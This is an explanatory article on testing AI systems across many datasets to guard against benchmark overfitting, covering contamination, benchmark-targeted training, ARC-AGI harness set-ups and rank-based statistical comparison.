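# Testing AI systems on many datasets as a guard against overfitting to single benchmarks, and its limits when the tests are well known

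## Benchmarks, test sets and what overfitting to them means

Multi-dataset evaluation means judging an AI system by its results on several datasets instead of one. Machine-learning researchers have long used it to guard against overfitting to a benchmark. A system overfits a benchmark when fitting it to that public test raises its score there more than it improves performance on similar material from elsewhere. Testing on several datasets is meant to expose this, because a trick that suits one should fail on the others. The protection is less certain once all the datasets are public and popular, because a developer can then fit a system to every one of them.

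### Training sets and test sets

A dataset is a collection of examples, each of which usually pairs an input with the correct output. MNIST, a 1998 dataset of handwritten digits, pairs each 28-by-28-pixel image with the digit it shows. Its most common version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, according to *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. A developer runs a learning algorithm on the training set, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model's outputs mostly match the correct ones. The developer then runs the trained model on the test images, which were not used in training, and counts its mistakes.

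Nobody needs those particular 10,000 digits read. The count matters as an estimate of how often the model will misread digits that nobody has written yet. *Fairness and Machine Learning* calls this the holdout method, and its logic needs two quantities:

- test error = the share of examples in the test set that the model gets wrong
- population error = the probability that the model gets a new example wrong, when the example comes from the same source

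According to the University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, test error is an unbiased estimate of population error if the test items really come from the source of interest. The estimate may be too high or too low on any one test, but it is right on average. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, put the 95% margin of error for 10,000 examples at no more than one percentage point either way. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so a test of 200 questions can be off by about seven points, enough to rank the worse of two systems first.

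The estimate is reliable only if the test examples come from the kind of material the user cares about and the model is independent of the particular examples in the test set. Error on the training set never meets the second condition. The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* points out in its chapter *Generalization* that the model depends explicitly on which training examples the developer happened to have, so its error on them is in general a biased guide to its error elsewhere.

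### Overfitting to training data and overfitting to a test

Ordinary overfitting is overfitting to the training set. A large enough model can memorize the label of every MNIST training image and still misread new digits. It might, for example, score 100% on the training images and 60% on the test images. Developers keep a separate test set to detect this problem.

Overfitting to a benchmark means fitting to the test set itself, so a good score on that test set is no evidence against it. Suppose a team repeatedly changes a model, tests it on the same 10,000 images and keeps whichever version scores higher. The images never enter the training data, but after hundreds of rounds the team has chosen its model partly by its scores on them, so the test set is no longer independent of the model. Choosing later systems based on earlier scores on the same test set is called adaptive reuse. In a 1973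 textbook quoted in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Duda and Hart called it a form of "training on the testing data" and warned that it often goes unnoticed until somebody collects new samples. A later textbook advises researchers to lock the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

In practice, however, researchers have come to use test sets heavily. In the speech-recognition programme that DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded in the 1980s, researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that popular test sets are now freely available online and draw millions of downloads and evaluations.

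### Benchmarks and suites

A benchmark is a test set together with a task, a scoring rule and usually a public ranking, or leaderboard. Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), count this combination as a benchmark only if a community of researchers has adopted it as a shared way of comparing methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes that researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark.

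*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two things that are often confused under the word "benchmark". A task is an abstract problem, such as classifying images. A learning problem is a particular dataset with a scoring rule, such as the ImageNet photographs scored by the percentage of correct labels. The paper defines a benchmark as a learning problem that people treat as an indicator of progress on a task. MMLU, for instance, is a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and company executives cite scores on it as a sign of their models' general capability.

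A suite is a group of benchmarks reported together, often with one average score. The first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of downloadable language models on the platform Hugging Face, included MMLU, the GSM8K mathematical word problems, and two other question sets, ARC and HellaSwag. If the organisers publish a separate score for each dataset, developers can see which test to work on, which is much harder to do from an average alone.

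Some organisers use a hidden test set, withholding the examples from developers, though they may still publish scores. Netflix did so in its 2006–2009 competition to predict film ratings. It kept about three million ratings secret, using half for a running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner. Secrecy prevents anyone from training on the examples but still allows adaptive reuse, because contestants can use the published scores to guide changes to their entries. Netflix's second half gave a check on that.

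### Fitting the examples and fitting the habits

A system can be fitted to a test set in two ways, and they differ in how far the resulting gain travels.

Sample overfitting means fitting a system to the particular examples in a test set. For example, two versions of an image classifier may be equally good, but one happens to correctly classify eleven blurred test photographs that the other gets wrong. The developer keeps that version and reports its slightly higher score, but the advantage disappears on new photographs from the same source.

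Distribution overfitting is fitting a model to the particular sources, formats and typical cases of a test set. Liao and colleagues cite a dataset of questions about pictures in which a model that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a…" is right 87% of the time, without using the picture. This strategy would work just as well on new questions written the same way, but it would be right only half the time if "yes" and "no" were equally common answers to such questions.

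A fresh test set contains new examples that were made in the same way as an existing benchmark and that the developers of the tested systems have not seen. It is only a partial check on overfitting. It can reveal overfitting to the benchmark's particular examples, but it usually shares the benchmark's quirks, so detecting overfitting to those requires a different dataset.

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues made nearly the same distinction in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011) for programs that learn by acting in a simulated environment. They separate data overfitting from environment overfitting, where the designer has tailored the learning method to one environment. Their extreme case is Mountain Car, a familiar exercise whose best solution is well known. A program with that solution built in will outscore every program that has to learn,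 no matter how many fresh runs are used to test them.

They also answer the objection that specialising is often what the user wants. They have no objection to fitting, which is customising a system to its target, the range of conditions in which it is supposed to work. Overfitting is customising it to the evaluation at the target's expense. The same behaviour can therefore be fitting or overfitting, depending on what the system is for. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from speech recognition. The reference transcripts of one popular benchmark, which uses recordings from the European Parliament, always have "Mr", while those of another, which uses audiobooks, have "Mister". The two spellings sound identical. A recogniser built only for the Parliament should write "Mr". A general-purpose recogniser that identifies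 the benchmark from the sound of the recording, and spells accordingly, scores higher on both tests without recognising speech any better. Real cases can also fall between the two kinds of overfitting, since the benchmark-specific behaviours reported in the paper often weakened on new speakers from the same Parliament.

### Contamination and benchmark-targeted training

Sample and distribution overfitting are names for what has happened to a score. Two further terms describe what went into the training.

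Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test examples or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident when developers train on text from the web. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) notes that it may involve only part of an example, which makes it hard to define exactly. In a clear example from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), the language model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered an algebra question from MMLU and then wrote out the test's next questions in order, with their options and correct answers.

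Benchmark-targeted training prepares a model for a particular benchmark without using its test examples. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares two hypothetical models, one that has seen three GSM8K-style problems and one that has seen 10,000. The first may still need to reason in several steps to solve the next problem, while the second may do little more than complete a familiar pattern.

Benchmark-targeted training is often called "benchmaxxing", but usage varies. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* strictly distinguishes benchmaxxing from contamination, for which it coins the term "benchleaking". Lebryk and colleagues use benchmaxxing more loosely, for any gain that comes from the peculiarities of a benchmark. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) prefer the term "training on the test task" and insist that the practice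 is not malpractice. They include quite mild measures, such as adding question-and-answer templates to the training text or choosing training data by how much it improves benchmark results.

Measuring how much of a gain on a benchmark is real requires comparing scores on that benchmark with scores on other tests. Knowing what was in the training data is not enough, because training on ten thousand math word problems may teach a model arithmetic it can use anywhere, and a test question that appeared once in a vast training set may have had no effect on the model.

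### Measuring the benchmark-specific gain

The benchmark-specific gain is the part of an improvement on a benchmark that does not appear on comparable tests which the developers had no chance to fit. As a formula:

benchmark-specific gain = (new score − old score on the benchmark) − (new score − old score on the unseen test)

Take an older system and two newer ones, A and B, with invented scores in per cent.

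| System | Public benchmark | Fresh test set, same recipe | Different dataset, same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 70 | 66 | 60 |
| A | 80 | 76 | 70 |
| B | 84 | 78 | 64 |

A has improved by 10 points on all three tests, so its benchmark-specific gain is 10 − 10 = 0 against either unseen test. B has improved by 14 points on the benchmark, 12 on the fresh test set and 4 on the different dataset. Its benchmark-specific gain is 14 − 12 = 2 points when measured against the fresh test set, which is sample overfitting. The gain is 14 − 4 = 10 points when measured against the different dataset, and the additional 8 points are distribution overfitting, provided the two datasets require the same ability. B leads the public ranking but trails A by six points on the different dataset.

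Every system in the table does worse on the unseen tests, A included, and this alone is no sign of overfitting. Rearranging the formula shows why:

benchmark-specific gain = (new system's drop from benchmark to unseen test) − (old system's drop)

On the different dataset, A and the older system both drop by 10 points. The simplest explanation is that its questions are harder. B drops by 20 points. Harder questions account for 10 of those points, and the other 10 are specific to B.

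Recht and colleagues split the difference between a system's errors on an old and a new test set into three parts: an adaptivity gap (the effect of fitting the old examples), a distribution gap (any systematic difference between the two tests, such as difficulty) and sampling error. Telling the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap requires comparing many systems. Later systems have had more opportunity to be tuned on the old test set, so their scores should drop further on the new one if tuning is to blame.

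This inference can fail. If every system learned from the same leaked questions, all their scores will drop together, and the overfitting will look like difficulty. Harder questions can also lower some systems' scores more than others. In the image tests that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, the weaker classifiers generally lost more than the stronger ones. A large drop is the strongest evidence of overfitting when other systems with about the same benchmark score drop much less. The result is also uncertain because the formula combines four scores, each with its own margin of error. With 1,000 questions in each test, the figures for B would be uncertain by five or six points either way, so its gain of 10 would be distinguishable from zero but its gain of 2 would not.

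### Internal and external validity

Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers on failures of evaluation across machine learning and sorted the failures using evaluation theory's distinction between internal and external validity. Internal validity means that the score is right for this test. It is undermined by comparing a new method with a badly tuned old one, or by overfitting from reuse of the test set. External validity means that progress on this test carries over to other tests and to the broader task. It fails when a model has learned to exploit a quirk of one dataset, even if its developers measured everything on that dataset correctly.

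Sample overfitting and contamination are thus failures of internal validity, and distribution overfitting is a failure of external validity. Multi-dataset evaluation is meant to secure external validity. Liao and colleagues argue that gains in a variety of settings justify more confidence in how a method will do on the next dataset for the same task. The machine-learning researcher Pat Langley had already written in 1988 that success in several natural domains is evidence of generality. Adding datasets does not repair the internal validity of each one. If the answers to ten tests have all leaked into the training data, all ten scores will be inflated. Liao and colleagues counted the datasets used in 103 papers from 2016 to 2021 and found an average of 4.1 per paper, with most papers using three or fewer.

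## How familiarity with a test set raises the score on it

A developer can fit a system to a test set and raise its score somewhat using only published scores, without seeing any test questions. Knowing what the test is like, such as how its pictures are framed or how answers are marked, allows a larger gain, and having the test examples allows the largest.

### Knowing only the scores

Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a system, each of which would get 70% of an endless supply of questions right, and tests them all on the same 400 questions. If their mistakes are independent, the scores will vary by luck with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, and the best of the 20 will typically score about 74%. If the team keeps that version and reports its score, the extra four points are sample overfitting. Real versions of one system share many mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

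A team can raise its score this way unintentionally, just by keeping the versions that score best on the test. The part of the gain that came from luck disappears on any other test, but some versions really are better than others, so the same procedure also selects improvements that carry over. Hiding the test examples would not prevent the lucky gains, just as it did not in the Netflix competition.

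Giving out fewer scores helps. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests (unrelated to the ARC question set mentioned earlier), warns AI companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool or expect rounds of optimisation based on its feedback. Its public contests give out more scores. In 2026, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries, or about 12 each (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). ARC Prize therefore keeps a separate private set of tasks for the final ranking.

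Selection by score can also happen across a whole field. *Clever Methods of Overfitting*, a 2005 blog post by the machine-learning researcher John Langford, lists eleven ways in which researchers overstate how well their systems will do. He had seen all eleven in practice and admitted to using two himself. Familiar ones include choosing a program's settings by its test score and reporting whichever measure of accuracy makes it look best. Another is "overfitting by review", in which ten people submit papers to a conference and the reviewers accept the one with the best result. Each author may have tested only once, but the published score is the best of ten. An anonymous reader replied that reviewers had twice rejected papers that tried to present performance realistically, once for "disappointing results" and once for "unfinished methods".

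One of those two was "old datasets". Once a dataset is out, researchers design an algorithm, look at its score, and design the next one accordingly. After years of this, scores on the dataset overstate how well the algorithms will do on future problems. Steven Salzberg had raised the same worry in 1997 about a widely used public collection of datasets. Langford noted that some conferences had used the same datasets for a decade, and he recommended simpler algorithms and more weight on newer datasets. He added that withholding the test examples keeps researchers from studying individual mistakes, which slows the overfitting but does not eliminate it.

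"Data set selection" means reporting results only on the datasets where a method does well. A method exactly as good as its rival will come out ahead on about ten of 20 datasets by chance, and a paper that reports only five of those ten will seem to show that the method is better in general. Langford called this very difficult to detect, since readers cannot see the datasets an author left out. It is a serious problem for multi-dataset evaluation because more datasets give a selective author more to choose from.

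His remedy was to compare methods on standard datasets and to choose datasets without using the test results. But standard datasets are mostly old, so using them conflicts with his advice to favour new ones. A fixed suite prevents authors from choosing their own datasets, but it also gives everybody the same datasets to fit.

### Knowing what the test is like

Knowing the general characteristics of a test can help developers raise a system's score on it, and Caltech 101 is a good example. Fei-Fei Li and three colleagues at the California Institute of Technology compiled it in 2003 as a common standard for object recognition. It has 9,146 pictures in 101 categories, such as faces, watches, ants and pianos, plus a category of backgrounds. To spare other researchers tedious preparation, the compilers cropped and resized the pictures to roughly 300 by 200 pixels. The object is usually in the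 middle with little clutter around it. They also flipped pictures of airplanes and motorcycles so that they all point the same way.

Someone who knows this much could build a crude recogniser by averaging 30 training pictures from each category, pixel by pixel, and labelling each new picture with the category whose average it most resembles. The average for motorcycles would be blurred but recognisable, because the motorcycles are about the same size, in the same place and facing the same way. Building the recogniser uses no test pictures or labels. It would be useless on a street photograph with a motorcycle in one corner, facing the other way.

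Knowing the category sizes, which range from a few dozen pictures to about 800, also helps. If the test pictures keep those proportions, a program that always names the largest category will be right nearly 9% of the time, against 1% for random guessing. This advantage disappears if the score is the average of the accuracies in each category, because the program then scores 100% in one category and 0% in the other 101, an average of about 1%.

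In 2008 Nicolas Pinto, David Cox and James DiCarlo showed that such weaknesses mattered in practice. A simple model of an early stage of visual processing in the brain, which they expected to be poor at real object recognition, outperformed leading systems on tests like Caltech 101. It did badly on a new test they made with fewer kinds of object but more variation in position, size and pose. They warned that tests like Caltech 101 could steer research in the wrong direction.

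A gain like this is distribution overfitting, but it can still carry over to another dataset that shares the characteristic. Caltech 256, the 2007 successor with 30,607 pictures, dropped the left-right alignment, which would make the averaging trick less effective, but it kept comparable problems. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros later measured how much worse recognisers perform when moved from one photograph collection to another.

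Again, nobody has to exploit the centring on purpose. A learning algorithm will pick it up from the training pictures by itself, and a researcher who keeps the highest-scoring design may never notice that the design depends on it. Hiding the test pictures would not help while the training pictures are public, because both have the same framing. Reviewers eventually responded by frequently rejecting papers that relied on Caltech 101 alone.

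Benchmark-targeted training can exploit a test's question format, expected style of answer and scoring rule, and the gain may well appear on several datasets at once. MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag are all multiple-choice tests, so practice with that format could raise a language model's score on all three, and a suite built from them would not reveal the cause.

OpenAI's o3 model is an early case with hidden tests. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that o3 scored 75.7% on a set of withheld visual puzzles from the first ARC-AGI test, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained the model on the public training puzzles, which exist for that purpose. The withheld puzzles were different but had the same format, so the score reflects both general reasoning and practice with this type of puzzle. Separating the two would require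 a copy of o3 without that practice. Models have since come close to a perfect score on the test. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, released by OpenAI in November 2026, at 98.5% on it and 95.8% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

### Knowing the examples

Public test examples can end up in a model's training data, again without anyone intending it. Audits have found this contamination in several named models. A memorised answer helps only with that question, so the gain should not carry over to a second dataset unless that dataset reuses the question or has also leaked. Keeping the examples hidden prevents contamination, but not the other ways that familiarity raises scores.

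Known examples can raise a score even if nobody trains on them. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize published 25 of the games and withheld others. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that won all 183 levels of the public games. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 on the same games by learning from GPT-5.6's manuals. For a rough comparison, ARC Prize lists Gemini 3.8 Flash, the successor to 3.7 Flash, at 35% on withheld games. The manuals show that one model can use another's discoveries, which is useful, but a player with a manual no longer has to discover the rules, which is the ability the test was designed to measure.

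Test questions are also hard to keep secret. To test a commercial model, an outside organisation has to send its questions to the company's servers. ARC Prize therefore calls the games it uses for these tests "semi-private". It requires the companies to agree not to retain the data, turns off web search so that the tasks do not leak through search queries, and releases a new version of the test about once a year.

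ARC Prize also watches the difference between scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can fit the public tasks more easily, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. The gap is hard to interpret because two sets of tasks are rarely equally difficult, and it also closes if a model gets nearly everything right on both. In ARC-AGI-3 the public games are the harder ones, so ARC Prize expects higher scores on the withheld games. GPT-5.6 Sol instead scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the withheld ones. That could be a sign of familiarity with the public games, but the evidence is weak because there are only 25 of them, so a single game can move the average by four points.

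### Tuning prompts, tools and agent software

Developers can now raise a score a great deal without changing the model. A language model only turns input into output, so to play one of the ARC-AGI-3 games it needs a program, called a harness, that sends it the current screen (a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours) and the legal moves, reads its reply, makes the move and sends the next screen. The harness determines how much of the earlier play the model can still consult, and it may let the model write and run code. The score measures the combination of model, harness, instructions and settings, and developers can tune each of these in any of the ways described above.

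*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on an open model. Its agents make a few moves at a time to test a guess about a game's rules. They record confirmed and rejected guesses in files, which they can still consult once the play is too long for the model to take in at once. The entry scored 75.56% on the contest's public ARC-AGI-3 ranking, running on a single graphics card and without training on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component, so it is hard to know how much would carry over to other tasks. Keeping notes on rejected guesses is probably useful to almost any agent, but short batches of moves may suit these games in particular.

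Tuning by score does not always add complexity. In an earlier round of the contest, ARC Prize gave third place to an entry whose best run had three of its features switched off: proposing several moves, choosing between them, and falling back on reversible moves when the model was unsure.

The largest gains on the public games came from more specialised software. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema, in which the model writes the rules of the game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what happens, and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 95.35% without any change to the model's weights. Part of this gain may be luck, because the developers reran any game that scored below 80, with the model set to reason longer, and kept the better score. Since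 only low scores could be replaced, the remaining errors in the scores mostly favour the model. A user with a new task usually has no score for choosing between attempts.

Running Schema on the withheld games would show whether its developers had fitted it to the 25 public games, but not whether the method works outside games with fixed, discoverable rules.

### GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

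In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which means completing every level in no more moves than a human baseline. It used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On ARC Prize's standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to Faisal. Other leading models show similar gaps between set-ups.

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
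| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

(The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's results table, which lists adapted scores for the other three models.) The ranking also depends on the set-up, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leading on the standard one and GPT-6.2 Astra on the adapted one.

The two set-ups differ in memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model on the standard set-up can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long.

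OpenAI had argued for this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, its staff examined the recorded games and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI pointed out that it trains its models with their reasoning retained and runs them that way in its own products.

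This has something in common with overfitting, because OpenAI looked for better settings in response to a low score and studied the public games to find them, which is the feedback process that Langford described. But OpenAI did not invent the settings for this test. In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who devised ARC-AGI, ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that different settings for different companies might make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

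A standard set-up is not necessarily neutral, even though everyone gets the same one. If one company trains its models to rely on retained reasoning and another trains its models to write thorough notes, a harness that keeps only the notes will favour the second company. Identical treatment still has some force as an argument for the standard set-up, as does ARC Prize's point that a future general intelligence ought to be able to manage with it.

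GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the standard score depends heavily on note-taking. On the adapted set-up, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% however much it was allowed to reason. On the standard set-up, it scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting, 17.5% at the lowest, and 35.2% with reasoning switched off. It may have scored higher with reasoning off than at the lowest setting because a model without hidden reasoning has to put its thoughts in the notes, where they remain available.

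The 100% score is the fairer measure of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do in such games when used as its maker intends. The 30-point gap between its scores seems to come mostly from losing its memory between moves. It is not good evidence of overfitting, because the model played withheld games in both cases, so memorising the public ones would not explain the difference. The settings do not fully explain the high scores either. The same two settings had brought GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3% on the public games, although The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributed GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% to the software. On the standard set-up, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September.

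Some of that rise could be specific to the benchmark. OpenAI might have improved the model's general ability to explore and plan, or trained it on many similar games, or both. Comparing the two set-ups cannot settle this, because the model would have had the same training in both. Finding out would require giving the older and newer models, with the same settings, unfamiliar tasks of another kind in which they must also discover the rules for themselves.

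## The argument for testing on a series of datasets

A program that has really learned to recognise motorcycles will find them in anybody's photographs. One that depends on Caltech 101's centred motorcycles, all facing the same way, will find them only in pictures like those. The argument for testing on a series of datasets generalises from such cases, and it has four premises:

1. Real competence raises the score on every dataset that calls for it.
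2. A benchmark-specific trick raises the score on one dataset.
3. The datasets differ in the features that tricks exploit.
4. Nobody has fitted the system to all of the datasets.

If all four hold, a system that does well on the whole series is probably competent, because otherwise it would need a separate trick for each dataset.

Suppose, for illustration, that an incompetent system has a one-in-five chance of scoring high on any given dataset through some trick, and that these chances are independent. It will score high on all of three datasets one time in 125, and on all of ten about one time in 10 million (0.2^10). A competent system would nearly always score high on all ten, so ten high scores would be overwhelming evidence of competence.

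If the datasets share a weakness, so that one trick works on all ten, the incompetent system gets ten high scores one time in five, and the nine extra datasets add no evidence. Or suppose the datasets differ, but developers have worked on each for so long that even an incompetent system has a 90% chance of a high score on it. That system will get ten high scores about 35% of the time, so a competent system is only about three times as likely to get ten high scores as an incompetent one.

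The argument depends most on the premise that nobody has fitted the system to all the datasets. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) describes the "big switch", in which a system recognises which problem it is facing and produces a ready-made solution. A system built this way for ten tests would get full marks on them and fail an eleventh. This is compatible with the other three premises, since competent systems would still do well on every test, each ready-made solution would work on only one test, and the tests could be as different as anyone liked. Differences between the tests would even help the system, because they make it easier to recognise which test is which.

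A suite's popularity undermines this premise in particular. Developers have little reason to study an obscure dataset and few published results to learn from. Once a suite becomes standard, they run every new system on all of it, find the lowest score and try to raise it. Ten rounds of this can leave a system with ten separate adjustments, each made as an ordinary improvement, without anyone deliberately building a switch. Hernández-Orallo observes that most systems contain what their designers have learned from the benchmark problems, so in a way the benchmarks evaluate the researchers.

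### What a trick is worth in a suite

Suppose an older system scores 70 on each of ten datasets. The table shows how four possible successors would compare with it.

| Successor | Rise in mean | Rise in median | Datasets improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement of 2 points everywhere | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 10-point trick on one dataset | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10-point tricks on three datasets | 3 | 0 | 3 |
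| 10-point tricks on all ten datasets | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Testing on a suite of datasets dilutes the effect of a trick that works on only one. A ten-point gain on one dataset adds one point to the mean of ten datasets and a fifth of a point to the mean of fifty. On ten datasets, three such tricks produce a higher mean than the real improvement, although the median and the number of datasets improved still reveal the difference. With ten tricks, one for each dataset, the mean and the median both favour the wrong system, and the number of datasets improved no longer distinguishes the two. No other summary of the scores would help, because a real improvement of ten points on every dataset would produce exactly the same scores.

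Dilution also gives developers less reason to look for tricks. On a single benchmark, a trick that adds 10 points is worth as much as a real improvement of 10 points. In a suite of ten, the trick is worth a tenth as much, so it is worth a developer's time only if it takes less than a tenth of the effort. But tricks can take that little effort, especially when per-dataset feedback shows developers where to look for them.

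### The UCI repository and the Friedman test

Researchers could not routinely test on many datasets until they had a shared collection of them. David Aha and graduate students at the University of California, Irvine, began one in 1987, which became the UCI repository, as Drummond and Japkowicz recount in *Warning*, a critique of benchmarking in machine learning. The repository made it easy to compare two algorithms on a dozen small problems from medicine, biology, banking and other fields.

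It was less clear how to decide which algorithm had won. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, reviewed five years of papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning and found no established procedure. Some authors counted wins and losses. Others tested every pair of algorithms separately, which makes some algorithms look better than others by chance. A few averaged the scores, which Demšar thought usually meaningless because a point on an easy problem may not be comparable to a point on a hard one. An average also lets one very high score offset poor results on other datasets.

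He recommended tests based on ranks, which treat each dataset as a single observation, so a comparison on 14 datasets has a sample size of 14 even if the datasets contain thousands of examples. For more than two algorithms he suggested the Friedman test, and illustrated it with four versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. One version has fixed settings. The others use the training data to tune m (the smallest number of examples that may be left at the end of a branch), cf (which controls how heavily the program prunes the tree), or both. The scores measure how well each version separates two classes, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Here are the scores on five of the 14 datasets, with ranks in brackets.

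| Version | Adult | Breast cancer | Lung cancer | Lymphography | Mushroom | Average rank on all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.763 (4) | 0.599 (1) | 0.583 (2.5) | 0.775 (4) | 1.000 (2.5) | 3.143 |
| m tuned | 0.768 (3) | 0.591 (2) | 0.583 (2.5) | 0.838 (3) | 1.000 (2.5) | 2.000 |
| cf tuned | 0.771 (2) | 0.590 (3) | 0.563 (4) | 0.866 (2) | 1.000 (2.5) | 2.893 |
| Both tuned | 0.798 (1) | 0.569 (4) | 0.625 (1) | 0.875 (1) | 1.000 (2.5) | 1.964 |

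Tied versions share the ranks they would have occupied. The four versions rank in opposite orders on the breast cancer and adult datasets, so a paper reporting only one of these datasets could have reached either conclusion. Every version gets a perfect score on the mushroom data, so those results cannot be used to rank them. A dataset supports the argument only if it is hard enough that more competent versions score higher.

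If the four versions were equally good, their average ranks should all be close to 2.5. The Friedman statistic measures how far they are from that. For N datasets and k systems it is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × (sum of the squared average ranks − k(k + 1)² / 4)

Here N is 14 and k is 4, which gives 8.4 × (26.105 − 25) = 9.28. Equally good systems would produce a value above about 7.8 only one time in 20, so the versions probably do differ. (Demšar prefers a refined form of the statistic, which leads to the same conclusion.)

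The test does not show which version is better. To compare every pair, Demšar uses a follow-up test that requires a gap of 1.25 between two average ranks, and the largest gap is only 1.18. If a researcher had decided beforehand to compare only the tuned versions with the untuned one, the required gap would be 1.16, which the version with both settings tuned just exceeds. Fourteen datasets are barely enough to detect an effect that looks fairly clear in the averages.

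Ranks limit the value of a single trick, because a system can do no better than first place on a dataset, however large its lead. But ranks also count a lead of 0.001 as much as a lead of 0.1. The calculation treats the datasets as independent observations, and it cannot detect fitting to the datasets, so a system with a separate trick for each of the 14 would have an average rank of 1 and pass.

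### Drawing the tests from a distribution

Whiteson and colleagues wanted to make fitting the test impossible, not just laborious. They proposed that the evaluator define a range of environments, assign each a probability, and draw new ones whenever somebody submits a program. In one competition task, a program had to keep a simulated helicopter hovering in a wind that changed from trial to trial. Its designer could practise as much as he liked without learning which wind the program would face, so the program had to adapt. Whiteson and colleagues assumed a designer who cares only about the score. They did not think researchers were really like that, but honest designers need not worry about their own bias if even such a designer could not fit the test.

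Whiteson and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a learning method that has to divide the range of its inputs into intervals. Normally the designer tells the program how wide the range is. They wrote a version that works out the range as it runs, which is useful in an unfamiliar environment but gives no advantage on a familiar benchmark, where the designer can look it up. They made randomised variants of three standard benchmarks by stretching, shifting and inverting the inputs. For each method they tried 3,024 configurations on 25 variants and tested the best on 100 new ones. The adaptive version did much better than one with a fixed range wide enough for every variant, and about as well as a "cheater" that received the correct range each time. The researchers conceded that they had designed the variants to favour adaptation. Still, the experiment shows that testing in a single fixed environment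 can hide a method's real advantage as well as suggest a false one.

If the recipe for making environments is public, a designer can still tailor a system to it. A program tuned to the organisers' idea of wind may fail in real wind, a form of distribution overfitting. Keeping the recipe secret gives better protection, but it requires a trusted third party and works best in a competition where everybody takes the test at about the same time. Comparing systems built five years apart would require somebody to keep the recipe secret for five years. The authors therefore expected a public recipe to be more practical for tracking progress, although it gives weaker protection.

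Few evaluators have followed the proposal. In a study for the OECD, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo had raters classify 36 AI benchmarks, competitions and datasets by 18 characteristics. Nearly all of the 36 used fixed datasets.

### Games for tuning and games for testing

The Arcade Learning Environment lets programs play games written for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues presented it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), where they called for tests that are varied, represent situations a system might face in practice, and come from an independent party. Independence matters because researchers who build their own tests may choose problems that suit the methods they already have. The Atari games meet this condition because their designers made them for human players.

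Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games, including Space Invaders and Seaquest, then tested the methods on 50 others drawn at random from 123 eligible games. They wrote that a researcher should ideally run the test games only once and change nothing afterwards. This procedure guarantees the fourth premise as long as people follow it.

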